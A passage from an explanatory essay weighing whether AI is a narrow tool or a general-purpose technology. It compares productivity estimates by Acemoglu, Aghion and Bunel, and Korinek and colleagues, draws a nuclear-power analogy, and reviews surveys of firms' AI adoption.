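Their profitability figure is better supported than Acemoglu's. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated how the 23% share would grow as AI became cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, a rate Aghion and Bunel took from research on computing prices, the share reaches about 50% in ten years. If costs fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%.

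The two papers' estimates of labor savings differ because they draw on the same few experiments in different ways. Acemoglu left out a study in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant because he considered its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. For customer service, they used the gain of about 25% after three months rather than the 14% gain in the first month. The average of 55.8%, 40% and 25% is about 40%.

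Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by choosing the lowest and highest plausible values for every input. They also estimated the gain by assuming that AI would repeat an earlier wave of growth. Labor productivity growth would rise by 1.3 points a year if AI matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched computers in the United States after 1995.

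Yet Aghion and Bunel describe the gain as transitory, writing that the gains from adoption will stop once the whole economy has adopted AI. In this part of their analysis, AI behaves like a narrower tool with a one-time gain. People can therefore agree that the gain will end even if their estimates of its size differ by a factor of ten.

### Which inputs are out of date

The 23% figure is now the most outdated. Acemoglu used it for the whole decade, as if AI would cost as much in 2034 as in 2024. But the price of computing on the graphics chips that Baily and colleagues compared fell by about 21% a year from 2007 to 2024, close to the rate that Aghion and Bunel assumed. Better methods reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance even faster, by about 65% a year. Firms can now also rent a general model that millions of others share, whereas much of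 the cost in the vision study came from building a separate system for each use.

Acemoglu's estimate stays small if only this input is corrected. At 50%, the gain is 1.4% over ten years, and at 80% it is 2.3%, or 0.23 points a year. To reach Aghion and Bunel's result, AI would also have to affect many more tasks or save much more on each.

Both are more likely now than in 2024. Eloundou and colleagues judged the models of early 2023, most of which people used by asking one question at a time, and the customer-service firm gave its staff the assistant about two years before ChatGPT came out. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software developers can probably save much more than 27% on some of their work today. It is less clear whether the average worker can, since most of the research still covers tasks with clear goals and easily checked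 answers.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from a research center that Acemoglu co-directs, lets readers try their own inputs. It also compares the two 2024 papers with Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. Korinek and colleagues describe three possible paths to 2030:

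| | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% | 40% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years | 6.8% in 10 years |
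| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 | 0.68 |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their totals are larger than the product of the percentages shown. For the extreme scenario, Hulten's shortcut of multiplying the inputs gives 14.4% and their full simulation gives 13.4%, so in their model the shortcut works fairly well even for very large changes.

Acemoglu's forecast is now about the same as their most cautious scenario, except that the gain takes ten years instead of six. He stood by it in Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), an interview published that June, repeating both the 0.55% gain and the 5% share of tasks. He argued that automation pays well only if machines are much cheaper or better than people. If a person does a task for $10 and AI does it for $9, including installation and checking, the saving is 10%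 of that task's cost, even if every firm in the country adopts AI. For large gains, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, which could do most work as well as people can.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), collected by the economist Joshua Gans, Acemoglu granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that AI companies may be producing a distorted form of intelligence. Aghion and Bunel have also kept their position, repeating their 2024 estimates with other economists in Arab News' *Ignore the doomsayers*.

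Acemoglu may still be right that the gain will be small, but 0.66% is hard to defend as a central forecast because it depends on AI getting no cheaper for a decade. A supporter of the narrow view would do better to forecast something like 2% over ten years, which is still small.

### Success where little had to change

Timothy Bresnahan, who wrote the original model of general-purpose technologies with Trajtenberg, reached a cautious view by looking at where AI had already made money. In Bresnahan (2024), *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, he found that its early commercial uses were narrow but extremely profitable, and that they came where firms did not need a digital transformation, which means rebuilding a company's operations around software and data. Every path he sees to wider use requires such a transformation.

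His earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), describes the two main uses of AI at the time. Matching engines choose which products or advertisements to show each customer, and user interfaces let people talk to a machine in ordinary language. The firms that profited most, such as Google and Facebook, were digital from the start.

At an August 2024 panel, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan explained why these uses came first. Modern AI is statistical, so it will sometimes be wrong. If Amazon shows a shopper four products and three are unsuitable, the shopper ignores them and loses nothing. Where a mistake would be serious, someone has to invent a way of working that catches it or makes it matter less. Bresnahan thought a lot of this invention was going on,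 but not enough for him to be confident of a boom in the 2020s.

The economist Carol Corrado gave the panel an example from the manufacturer Siemens. Factory software would recommend when to turn a dial, and a worker would decide. Siemens compared the recommendations with the worker's decisions, and let the software turn the dial itself only after its recommendations had proved right 99.9% of the time, which took years for a single dial. Bresnahan thought that such changes would take decades across the whole economy. Corrado also pointed out that a company can copy a rival's algorithm almost for free but not the data behind it, so each firm has to pay to collect its own.

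Generative AI weakens part of this argument, because a firm can use a chatbot without collecting any data first. Bresnahan himself said that generative AI could have an effect similar to that of graphical interfaces, which made personal computers much more valuable in the 1990s by letting almost anyone use a company's systems. He saw only shallow use in most firms, but thought that if it became as deep as the use at a few dozen leaders, the result could be one of the greatest productivity revolutions ever.

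By his count, about 6% of American companies then had an AI application that management knew about. The share of firms using AI has since grown to about 17%, by the Census Bureau's measure. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Bresnahan's argument would fail if firms that were not already digital began to rebuild their operations around AI, but a count of users doesn't measure that.

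### More of the same digital trend

Bresnahan told the panel that AI was so far "basically a continuation of the computer and communications revolution". If he is right, AI's gains mostly replace those of earlier software, and growth does not speed up.

In another paper from the American Economic Association session, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues estimate that software, together with research on software, accounted for half of the 2% annual growth in US labor productivity from 2017 to 2024. They take this as a sign that AI is already in the productivity statistics, and their central estimate is that it will add up to one percentage point a year in the United States. Someone with the narrow view can reply that most of those years came before ChatGPT. Software was adding about a percentage point a year without generative AI, which may just be the newest kind of software.

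The 27% saving in Acemoglu's formula comes from comparing people who have AI with people who have the ordinary software of the early 2020s. That software would also have improved over ten years. If those improvements would have saved 10% on the same tasks without AI, AI's own contribution falls to 17%, and the gain over the decade falls from 0.66% to 0.42%.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks we would be lucky if AI matched even the short computer boom. He argues that AI automates something fundamentally different from what personal computers and the internet did, and creates a bottleneck that they largely avoided. The need to check AI's work could be one such bottleneck. A spreadsheet adds up a column correctly every time, so nobody has to redo the sum, but a lawyer still has to read a contract that AI has drafted. The lawyer's reading speed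 then limits how many contracts the firm can handle, however quickly AI writes them.

### Nuclear power

People expected civilian nuclear power to be a general technology, but it stayed narrow. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries apply atomic energy to farming, medicine and electricity. The next year Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that electricity would become "too cheap to meter".

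For about twenty years the evidence seemed to support them. Engineers built reactors for submarines and for a merchant ship, the *Savannah*. The government spent about $1 billion on a nuclear aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, and it tested nuclear rocket engines and nuclear explosives for digging. Ford designed a concept car with a small reactor in the back. Power reactors grew from 60 megawatts at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 to over 1,000 in the 1970s. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967 and about forty in 1973, and the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000.

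The United States ended up with just over 100 nuclear power reactors. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nuclear plants have supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity since around 1990, which is a large contribution from a technology with one main use. Other uses mostly stayed small or disappeared, although navies still run submarines on reactors and hospitals use radioactive materials made in them.

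Three of the early signs were misleading. The long list of uses consisted of things engineers could build, but almost none was cheaper than the existing alternative. The *Savannah* worked, but it could not compete with ships that burned oil. The boom in orders began with reactors that manufacturers sold at fixed prices and at a large loss, so the orders were poor evidence of what nuclear power cost. And the reactors got bigger without getting cheaper. According to the Energy Information Administration, US plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times what their builders had estimated, partly because safe operation required more than the early designs had allowed for.

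Even with better engineering, nuclear power would also have supplied the same electricity as coal. A reactor produces heat, which makes steam, which turns a generator, just as in a coal plant. Cheap nuclear power would therefore have given factories little reason to invent anything that cheap coal power would not. Americans spend about 2% of GDP on electricity, and generation accounts for roughly half of that. As a rough estimate from Hulten's theorem, even free generation would have raised output by only about 1%, apart from any new uses it might have encouraged.

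AI does not share the problems that most harmed nuclear power's prospects. It has become cheaper for its users, and people in many occupations use it for different things. But people could still repeat two of the mistakes made about nuclear power. If AI companies are selling their services for less than they cost to provide, today's usage overstates what customers will pay for later. And AI could become more expensive as firms move from low-stakes uses to medicine, law or finance, where they have to pay for checking and security.

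### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's formula covers savings on tasks that people already do. If power made up 2% of a factory's costs in 1900 and electricity cut that by 30%, the formula would have given a gain of 0.6%, very close to Acemoglu's figure for AI. That would have been a fair estimate for a factory that kept its shafts and belts. But it would have left out the single-story buildings and new layouts that came with unit drive, and with them much of the productivity surge in the 1920s.

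New tasks are missing too, and Acemoglu agrees that they matter. He told Lichtenberg that the real way for AI to complement workers is to let them do things they could not do before, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. But in his paper he warned that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate users online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

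The calculation also leaves out new products. The matching engines Bresnahan describes earned hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing human workers at particular tasks, because nobody had ever employed people to choose an advertisement for each visitor to a website. A formula based on existing jobs would have put the saving at about zero, even though these engines were AI's largest commercial success before ChatGPT. This is a good reason to treat 0.66% as an estimate of only one kind of gain.

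New firms are also absent, and they could change the answer in either direction. Start-ups may build their operations around AI from the beginning, which older companies cannot easily do. But Aghion and Bunel fear that a few very large companies already control the data and computing power that newcomers need. They argue that the computer boom faded partly because such firms grew large enough to discourage new competitors, and that this time they are dominant from the start.

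The last omission is faster research, the kind of gain the microscope brought. Aghion and Bunel left it out of their 0.68 points because they thought it was too hard to estimate. They pointed out, for example, that AI can propose millions of new materials, but researchers still have to test them in a laboratory.

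## The case that AI changes how invention is done

Some economists think faster research is the most important thing that Acemoglu's formula leaves out. They consider the light bulb and the electric motor poor guides to AI, because AI can do part of the research itself, and long-run growth depends on how fast researchers come up with new ideas.

The notion of an invention in the method of invention is older than computers. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead used a similar phrase in 1925 for what he considered the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied it to hybrid corn, which gave breeders a technique for producing better corn for each locality. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, draw on earlier work to sort technologies this way:

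| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change research | Bessemer steel converter, industrial robots | Steam, electricity |
| Changes research | Hybrid corn | Computers and communications, deep learning |

Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, changed how people make software. Programmers typed the rules and the advice of grandmasters into Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess software can now learn good moves from data. But computers are in the same cell of the table as deep learning, and they gave the United States only about nine years of strong growth, so a technology can change research without raising growth for long.

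### How faster research raises growth

Korinek and colleagues use a standard equation for the growth of ideas, meaning what people know about how to produce things:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86

Research effort includes equipment and computing as well as researchers' time. Dividing by the stock of ideas accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. When the stock is 1% larger, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about 2.9% more effort. The exponent comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the United States had been halving about every 13 years.

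A tool for producing goods raises output once. A tool for research adds ideas every year, and the additions accumulate, because any number of firms can use the same idea. Suppose AI doubled research effort overnight and nothing else changed. Without AI, ideas would grow 1.67% a year in the model. With the doubling, the equation gives:

| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas, compared with no AI |
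|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | Same |
| 10 | 2.4% | 12% larger |
| 30 | 1.9% | 22% larger |
| Eventually | 1.7% | 27% larger |

Growth is still above its old rate after thirty years, whereas the narrow tool in the earlier example stopped adding to growth after ten. But half of the gain takes eleven years to arrive, and growth eventually returns to its old rate. AI would have to keep multiplying research effort year after year to keep growth high.

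### An estimate for the United States and Europe

Bontadini and colleagues took a different route. They divide the economy into an upstream part, which produces commercial knowledge such as software, designs and marketing, and a downstream part, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. If TFP grows faster upstream, labor productivity rises for two reasons. Firms produce knowledge more cheaply, and because it is cheaper, the whole economy uses more of it:

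production effect = upstream share of output × upstream lead in TFP growth

use effect = upstream share of income × upstream lead in TFP growth ÷ labor's share of income

For the United States they set both upstream shares at 15%, the lead at 2.5 points a year and labor's share at 60%:

(0.15 × 2.5) + (0.15 × 2.5 ÷ 0.60) = 0.375 + 0.625 = 1.0

AI would raise annual US labor productivity growth by about one percentage point. The estimate for Europe, which uses upstream shares of 10% and a lead of 1 point, is about 0.3 percentage points. European firms invest less in commercial knowledge, and TFP in Europe's software industries has grown more slowly.

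The lead of 2.5 points is the weakest assumption. From 2012 to 2017, TFP in US software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in the nonfarm business sector. From 2017 to 2024 the gap was 4.7 points. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole 2.6-point increase to generative AI, although most of those years came before ChatGPT's release. They also apply a figure for software to all commercial knowledge, including advertising and design. They support this by noting that the price of such knowledge fell about 2.5 points a year relative to other business output from 2019 to 2022, but some of that fall would presumably have happened without generative AI. With a lead of 1 point, their method gives 0.4 points a year for the United States, and with 5 points it gives 2.0.

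The estimate also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Bontadini and colleagues explicitly leave out the possibility that AI will transform science, and they leave out the gains when firms learn from one another's inventions. Their figure describes an economy that has fully adjusted, and their model does not estimate how long the adjustment takes.

People who make this case have a good reason to expect AI's economic gains to show up sooner than steam's did. Steam added little at first because it was a small part of the economy, with a weight of about 0.2% in Britain from 1760 to 1800. US software industries already account for about 6% of the nonfarm business economy, and firms' investment in all commercial knowledge equals about 18% of output in most of the private sector. If AI makes the work of producing software and other commercial knowledge much more productive, the gain will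 be large enough to measure.

### Three paths to 2030

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, whose inputs appear beside Acemoglu's above, lead to these results at the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | Same | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
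| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | Same | 0.07% larger | 0.20% larger | 0.61% larger |

Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. Even the substantial scenario would bring faster growth than the 4.7% of 1999, the highest annual rate of the 1990s boom. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

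The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It falls because, when AI takes over a task completely, the task's whole cost moves from wages to the owners of equipment and software, even if the firm saves very little. New tasks for people offset part of the loss. A rough version of the calculation is:

fall in labor share = 0.60 × share of work done with AI × part of that done without a worker × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

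In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of work, three-quarters of it without a worker, and one new task appears for every four that AI automates:

0.60 × 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.04

The labor share drops four percentage points in about four years, nearly as much as it fell over the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, although the economy is a third larger.

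Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so in the extreme scenario a 32% larger economy does 32% more research. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year by 2030, and a few years of slightly faster growth make little difference. The 15% growth in GDP comes from automating work that people already do. The extreme scenario is in effect Acemoglu's calculation with much larger inputs, and someone who expects AI to make no important discoveries could still accept it.

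Korinek and colleagues say that their research effect is probably a lower bound, partly because research doesn't improve AI in their model. They choose a path for AI's abilities in advance, so any help that AI gives in building better AI has to be included in that path.

### When AI research improves AI

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of feedback. In their model, advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. If the two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth keeps accelerating. A simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years.

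Korinek has warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He also leads research at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people expecting AI to be powerful. But he put his name to both results, and they are consistent. Research adds very little by 2030 if AI's progress does not depend on it, but could add an enormous amount if better AI quickly leads to better AI. Which is closer to the truth depends on how far AI can speed up its own development before it runs short of computing power or good experiments.

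Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, argues that productivity statistics might show no sign of such an explosion beforehand. He expects AI's advances to bring diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, so that AI and technology in general grow at the same rate and productivity growth stays steady. AI still becomes more capable in absolute terms, and eventually it can innovate without people. Growth then moves to a much higher rate or keeps accelerating. Galor ranks this change with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

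Years of ordinary productivity growth would barely help decide between Galor's theory and the view that AI is a narrow tool, because both predict ordinary growth before AI reaches the threshold. A more informative test would be whether AI can choose and complete research projects on its own in fields where the results matter to industry.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who worked on the scenarios with Korinek, doubts that the gains will come quickly. He points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such steps weak links because they limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the steps.

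For example, suppose a research project takes ten months, four at a desk and six in a laboratory. If AI made the desk work instantaneous, the project would still take six months, so researchers would finish two-thirds more projects a year. By the equation above, a two-thirds increase in research effort would eventually make the stock of ideas about 20% larger, and the first half of that gain would take about twelve years.

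Past automation gives some support to Jones's argument. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe AI as the latest stage of a process that has lasted at least 200 years, and ask how this fits with the steady growth rates of most of the twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster for capital than for workers. Much of the benefit of automation came from shifting tasks to capital. Yet total growth did not explode, as we would expect if weak links held it back. Defenders of the third hypothesis have to explain why AI will remove these limits when earlier machines did not. Their best answer is that earlier machines could not do research themselves.

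AI could also make some research worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models AI as a tool that condenses existing knowledge, which people then recombine into new ideas. Condensing saves researchers effort but can filter out details that would have been useful later. In the model, AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but in between, faster progress in AI can slow innovation. This result is theoretical, and only data on actual research could establish whether any field is in that middle range.

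### From a discovery to the productivity statistics

Mathematics has fewer physical weak links than most sciences, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This is strong evidence about what AI can do in research, but it may barely show up in economic statistics. Theorems aren't sold, and US statisticians value research mostly by what it costs, so a proof that takes a day of computing adds less to measured GDP than one that takes a mathematician ten years. The proof raises TFP only when someone uses it to make a better product or a cheaper process, which in pure mathematics may take decades or never happen.

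New drugs have a clear but slow route to market. Suppose AI cuts the time to find a promising compound from four years to one. Trials in people and regulatory review then commonly take around eight years. A project that starts in 2026 would deliver its drug in 2035 instead of 2038, too late to affect any productivity figure this decade. AI could do more by choosing better compounds, since roughly nine in ten that enter human trials fail. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the cost of trials for each approved drug would fall by about half. But companies would learn whether the success rate had improved only as the trials finished, and GDP leaves out much of what patients gain from a longer life.

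Software improvements can raise TFP much sooner, because a company can send them to every customer on the day they are ready. Any TFP gains from AI in research will probably appear in software first. Those gains would be weak evidence for the third hypothesis, since a narrow tool that was good at programming would also produce them.

### Signs that AI is changing research

Stronger evidence would be rising research output per dollar in fields that depend on laboratories, factories or trials. Official statistics on research spending don't measure discoveries, so analysts would have to compare spending with physical results, as Bloom and colleagues did with crop yields and the density of computer chips. They found a long decline in research productivity, so even a few years of steady productivity across several such fields would be unusual. A tool that only saved time on existing tasks would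 be unlikely to cause it.

A broad rise in TFP growth around 2030 would also support the third hypothesis, because the history of electricity and computers suggests that a general-purpose technology would not produce one until the late 2040s at the earliest. But it would be weaker evidence than rising research output per dollar, because a general-purpose technology that spread quickly could also bring early gains. Economists would need to trace the rise to new products and processes before crediting faster research.

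A falling labor share would be harder to interpret. The share had already reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional figure of 60%, so the change in the share is a better guide than its level. A fall of half a point, as in their modest scenario, would be impossible to separate from the earlier decline. A fall of four points by 2030 would be hard to explain without more automation than electricity or the computer brought in so short a time. Even then, the cause could be AI doing ordinary office work, which lowers the labor share in all three scenarios.

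## How widely AI is used and what it has spawned

If AI is a narrow tool, its use should level off once firms have applied it to a few functions such as coding, writing and customer support. If it is a general-purpose technology, it should keep spreading to new industries and functions, and firms that already use it should keep finding more uses for it. The number of users alone can't distinguish the two, since a narrow tool like the light bulb also reached nearly every workplace. Better evidence comes from the range of work each firm does with AI and from what firms outside the AI industry invent with it.

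### Why estimates of adoption run from 25% to 90%

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best guide to how many US firms use AI. Every two weeks the bureau surveys about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI in any business function, and the new wording raised the share to about 17%.

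The increase since then is real growth. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, reproduces the bureau's results, which show the share rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. Growth sped up over that period, from 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to April 19 to 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. The newest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0%.

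The last two results need a caveat because the bureau changed the survey's wording again. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the bureau to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by a note that the old name was AI. The first result after the change was 0.4 points lower than the previous one, a difference within the survey's usual movement.

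People have already mistaken a pause in this survey for a plateau. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by firms with at least 250 employees slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison redrew the chart a year later, and on the broader question the share for these firms had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

Other sources give much higher figures. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organizations that regularly use AI. But the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software, found that 55.9% of its US business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses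 are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, tries to explain why three US surveys produced different figures for AI use. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives implied that 78% of workers worked for employers that used AI.

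| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | October 2026 | 25% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers who have used AI at work (Gallup) | Late 2025 | 50% |
| Ramp's US customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | 56% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78% |
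| Respondents whose organization uses AI (McKinsey) | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Allen thinks estimates of AI use differ mainly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that weights firms equally will produce a lower figure than one that weights workers equally.

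Weighting by employment explains less of the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures than Allen suggests. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting the bureau's own answers this way raises the share from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. Most of the gap must come from who answers and what they count as use. Allen offers some possible reasons: people who fill in the Census form may think only substantial use counts, about a tenth of them answer that they don't know, and executives may feel pressure to present their firms as modern.

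The measured level of adoption therefore depends heavily on the survey, and the trend within a single survey is more informative. The Census trend shows that AI has not yet saturated its market, but it barely helps distinguish a general-purpose technology from a narrow tool, since a narrow tool that suited three-quarters of firms would also still be spreading.

Firms' forecasts of their AI use could give early warning of a plateau, because they have become fairly accurate. According to a summary of Bureau of Economic Analysis research in TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the expected share at 20% to 23% between December and May. Actual use passed the top of that range by the autumn,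 so firms were, if anything, too cautious.

### How much the users use it

Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Gallup's figures are similar, at 50% and 13%. Both of the population survey's figures had grown by about a third in a year, so more workers were using AI, but daily users remained roughly 29% of all users.

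Executives are light users too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week on it. If AI doubled what an executive got done in those hours, it would save 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a forty-hour week.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms whose workers used generative AI mostly used it for writing, analyzing documents and searching for information, and 65% of them used it for three or fewer kinds of task. This is some of the best evidence for the narrow view, because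 these functions are similar to the ones in which that view predicts AI will stall.

A single survey can't distinguish a firm that has stopped at three functions from one that has only just started. Averages can also mislead about the direction of change. Suppose ten firms each use AI in five functions, and a year later they each use it in six, while ten new firms have begun with one function each. The average has fallen from 5 to 3.5, even though every established user has expanded its use. Following the same firms over time avoids these problems.

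*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that large organizations buy for their staff. It measures output in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model generates. Total output in March 2026 was seven times its June 2025 level. Among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, output was about four times its June 2025 level. These firms therefore accounted for about half of the growth, since their output grew by about three times the June 2025 total while overall output grew by six times that total.

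This is better evidence of deepening use than any count of adopters, and a narrow tool near saturation would be unlikely to produce it. But OpenAI employs or pays all five researchers, and its customers are larger than other US public companies and spend more on research and administration. Token counts also exaggerate growth in use if newer models write longer answers to the same request.

Small firms may be expanding their use of AI much more slowly. Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reports that the number of AI tools small businesses use rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. That fits the narrow view, although a firm can now do much more with one tool.

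Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, compared blog posts written in its chat products with those written in Claude Code, which carries out longer tasks by itself (Anthropic, 2026). The median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. People who hand over whole tasks spend less time with AI but get more work from it. Surveys of which tasks AI does will capture this work, which surveys of how often people use it will increasingly miss.

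### Industries and occupations

AI use is highest in industries where most work is office work. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census working paper. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey, shows farming, transportation and construction far behind and manufacturing in the lower half of industries.

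Industries that were slower to adopt AI are using it more, but they aren't clearly catching up. Allen reports that the share of manufacturing workers who use generative AI at work grew by 58% in a year, to about 40%, while the share in finance grew by about 30%, to 63%. Manufacturing's percentage growth was higher because it started from a lower share. It gained 14.5 points and finance gained roughly as many, so the gap between them stayed at about 23 points.

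AI's spread across industries is also weaker evidence for the general-purpose view than it looks, because every industry has office work. A builder who uses AI to write bids counts as a construction firm that uses AI, even if nothing has changed on the building site. Health care has a similar divide. Its firms use AI slightly more than the average US firm, but nursing and residential care facilities use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers, according to Kent Applied. Gains in hands-on nursing, construction and farm work would be much harder to explain if AI were a narrow tool.

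AI use varies even more by occupation than by industry. Computing and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of US jobs and, by Anthropic's figures, about 30% of Claude's use. Managers hold 7% of jobs and account for 4% of sessions. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so use of other models is probably spread more evenly across occupations.

Concentrated use at one point in time fits both hypotheses. Anthropic argued in 2025 that new technologies typically start in a few places and a few tasks, as electricity did. To tell the hypotheses apart, we need to know whether concentration falls over time. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition, *Learning curves*, that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, between November 2025 and February 2026. This seems to favor the general-purpose view, but two of the causes have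 little to do with AI entering new kinds of work. Programmers were moving from the chat service to other Anthropic products, and personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total.

Concentration rose in the traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software. The ten most common tasks made up 28% of that traffic in August 2025 and 33% in February 2026. Nearly all the work tasks in the February data had also appeared in earlier samples. The share of occupations in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed close to 49%, although Anthropic had released two stronger models since the previous sample began. Three months is a short time, but if better models keep arriving and this share stays near half, the view that AI is a narrow tool will look stronger.

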